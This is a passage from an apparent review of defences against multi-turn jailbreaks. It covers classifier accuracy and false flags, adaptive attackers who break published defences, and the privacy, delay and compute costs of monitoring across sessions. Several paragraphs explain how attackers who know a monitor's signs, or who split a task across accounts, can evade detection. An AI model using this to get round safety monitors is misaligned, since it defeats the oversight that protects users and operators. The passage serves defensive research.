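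The classifier's accuracy fell from 96 percent at the first turn to 49 percent at the fourth, but most of its errors mistook one risk for another. It labelled a harmful message harmless in at most 7 percent of cases, so nearly every attack still received some warning. A fixed warning on every message might have worked almost as well, and comparing the two would show how much the classifier contributed.

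It also flagged 45 of 100 harmless requests. A classifier based on Claude Sonnet flagged 16, but Sheoran and Hao did not use it for the defence. They conclude that 45 percent is unacceptable in a clinic. The requests come from XSTest and were written to resemble unsafe ones, so ordinary patients' requests would probably be flagged less often. An unnecessary warning may also do less harm than a refusal, if the chatbot can still answer the question.

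### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

Many of these results come from attacks designed before the defence existed. Such tests are useful, but a real attacker can change methods after a failure. Recorded conversations are particularly limited because the attacker wrote each message in response to an undefended model. If the defence had blocked the third message, for example, a live attacker would have tried something else, and the recording does not include that attempt.

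Attackers may also learn about a defence from published papers, or run an open one on their own machine and practise against it without a query limit. If they know that a monitor looks for a particular sign of manipulation, they can try to avoid showing it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that attacks optimised against their prompts or scoring could weaken their defence. Miah and colleagues warn that someone who knows the list of 11 signs could design messages to avoid them, or try to manipulate the assessment that the model writes.

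*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined 12 published defences and found that attackers who adapted to each defence broke most of them, even though the original papers had reported attack success near zero for most of them.

The attackers in the live tests described here knew different amounts about the defences. Shen and colleagues' attacker learned from blocks and replies, while the adaptive attack on BarrierSteer optimised against the defended model. Sheta and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the gradient score, but Crescendo evaded their detector without being designed to, so an informed attacker should do at least as well. For the other defences, attack success rates of a few percent apply to the attacks tested, and an attacker who has studied the defence is likely to succeed more often.

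### What wider monitoring costs

The most obvious drawback is false alarms, which can outnumber real detections when attacks are rare. Suppose again that one conversation in a thousand is an attack. A monitor that catches every attack and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations will flag about ten harmless conversations for each attack. The operator can respond to a flag with a slower check instead of an immediate refusal, as in Anthropic's two-stage design, but a person or another system then has to examine the extra cases.

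Delay varies greatly between methods. Ma and colleagues' monitor took about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 with Llama on a single graphics card, mostly spent on the history. Few people would accept such a delay in an ordinary chat. TRACE writes an average of 251 extra tokens before replying in a harmless conversation and 521 under attack. Shen and colleagues say their small monitor adds negligible delay.

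A monitor that rereads the full history at every turn uses a lot of compute in long conversations. If each of 20 turns adds 500 tokens, the conversation contains 10,000 tokens, but the monitor reads 105,000 in total. Saving intermediate results reduces the work. Summarising the history would also shorten the input, but in Shen and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard still missed 99 percent of attacks when it read another model's summary. A summary can easily omit the detail that makes a later answer dangerous.

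Linking sessions reduces users' privacy, because the operator has to keep conversations for longer and connect them to an account, a device or some other sign of identity. The result is a detailed record of people's questions about their health, work and relationships, which an employee could misuse or a thief could steal. When several people share a device, the monitor can also mistake their questions for one person's. Even correctly linked sessions can mislead it, since a chemistry teacher may ask over several months for many of the same facts as an attacker.

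OpenAI already runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. Linking a user's conversations can catch someone who divides a task among sessions on one account, but a determined attacker may open several accounts or take part of the task to another company's chatbot. The operator then sees only part of the task, however much it records about its own users. Wider monitoring is therefore easiest to justify for severe harms, and for a limited period after the operator finds specific grounds for suspicion in a session.
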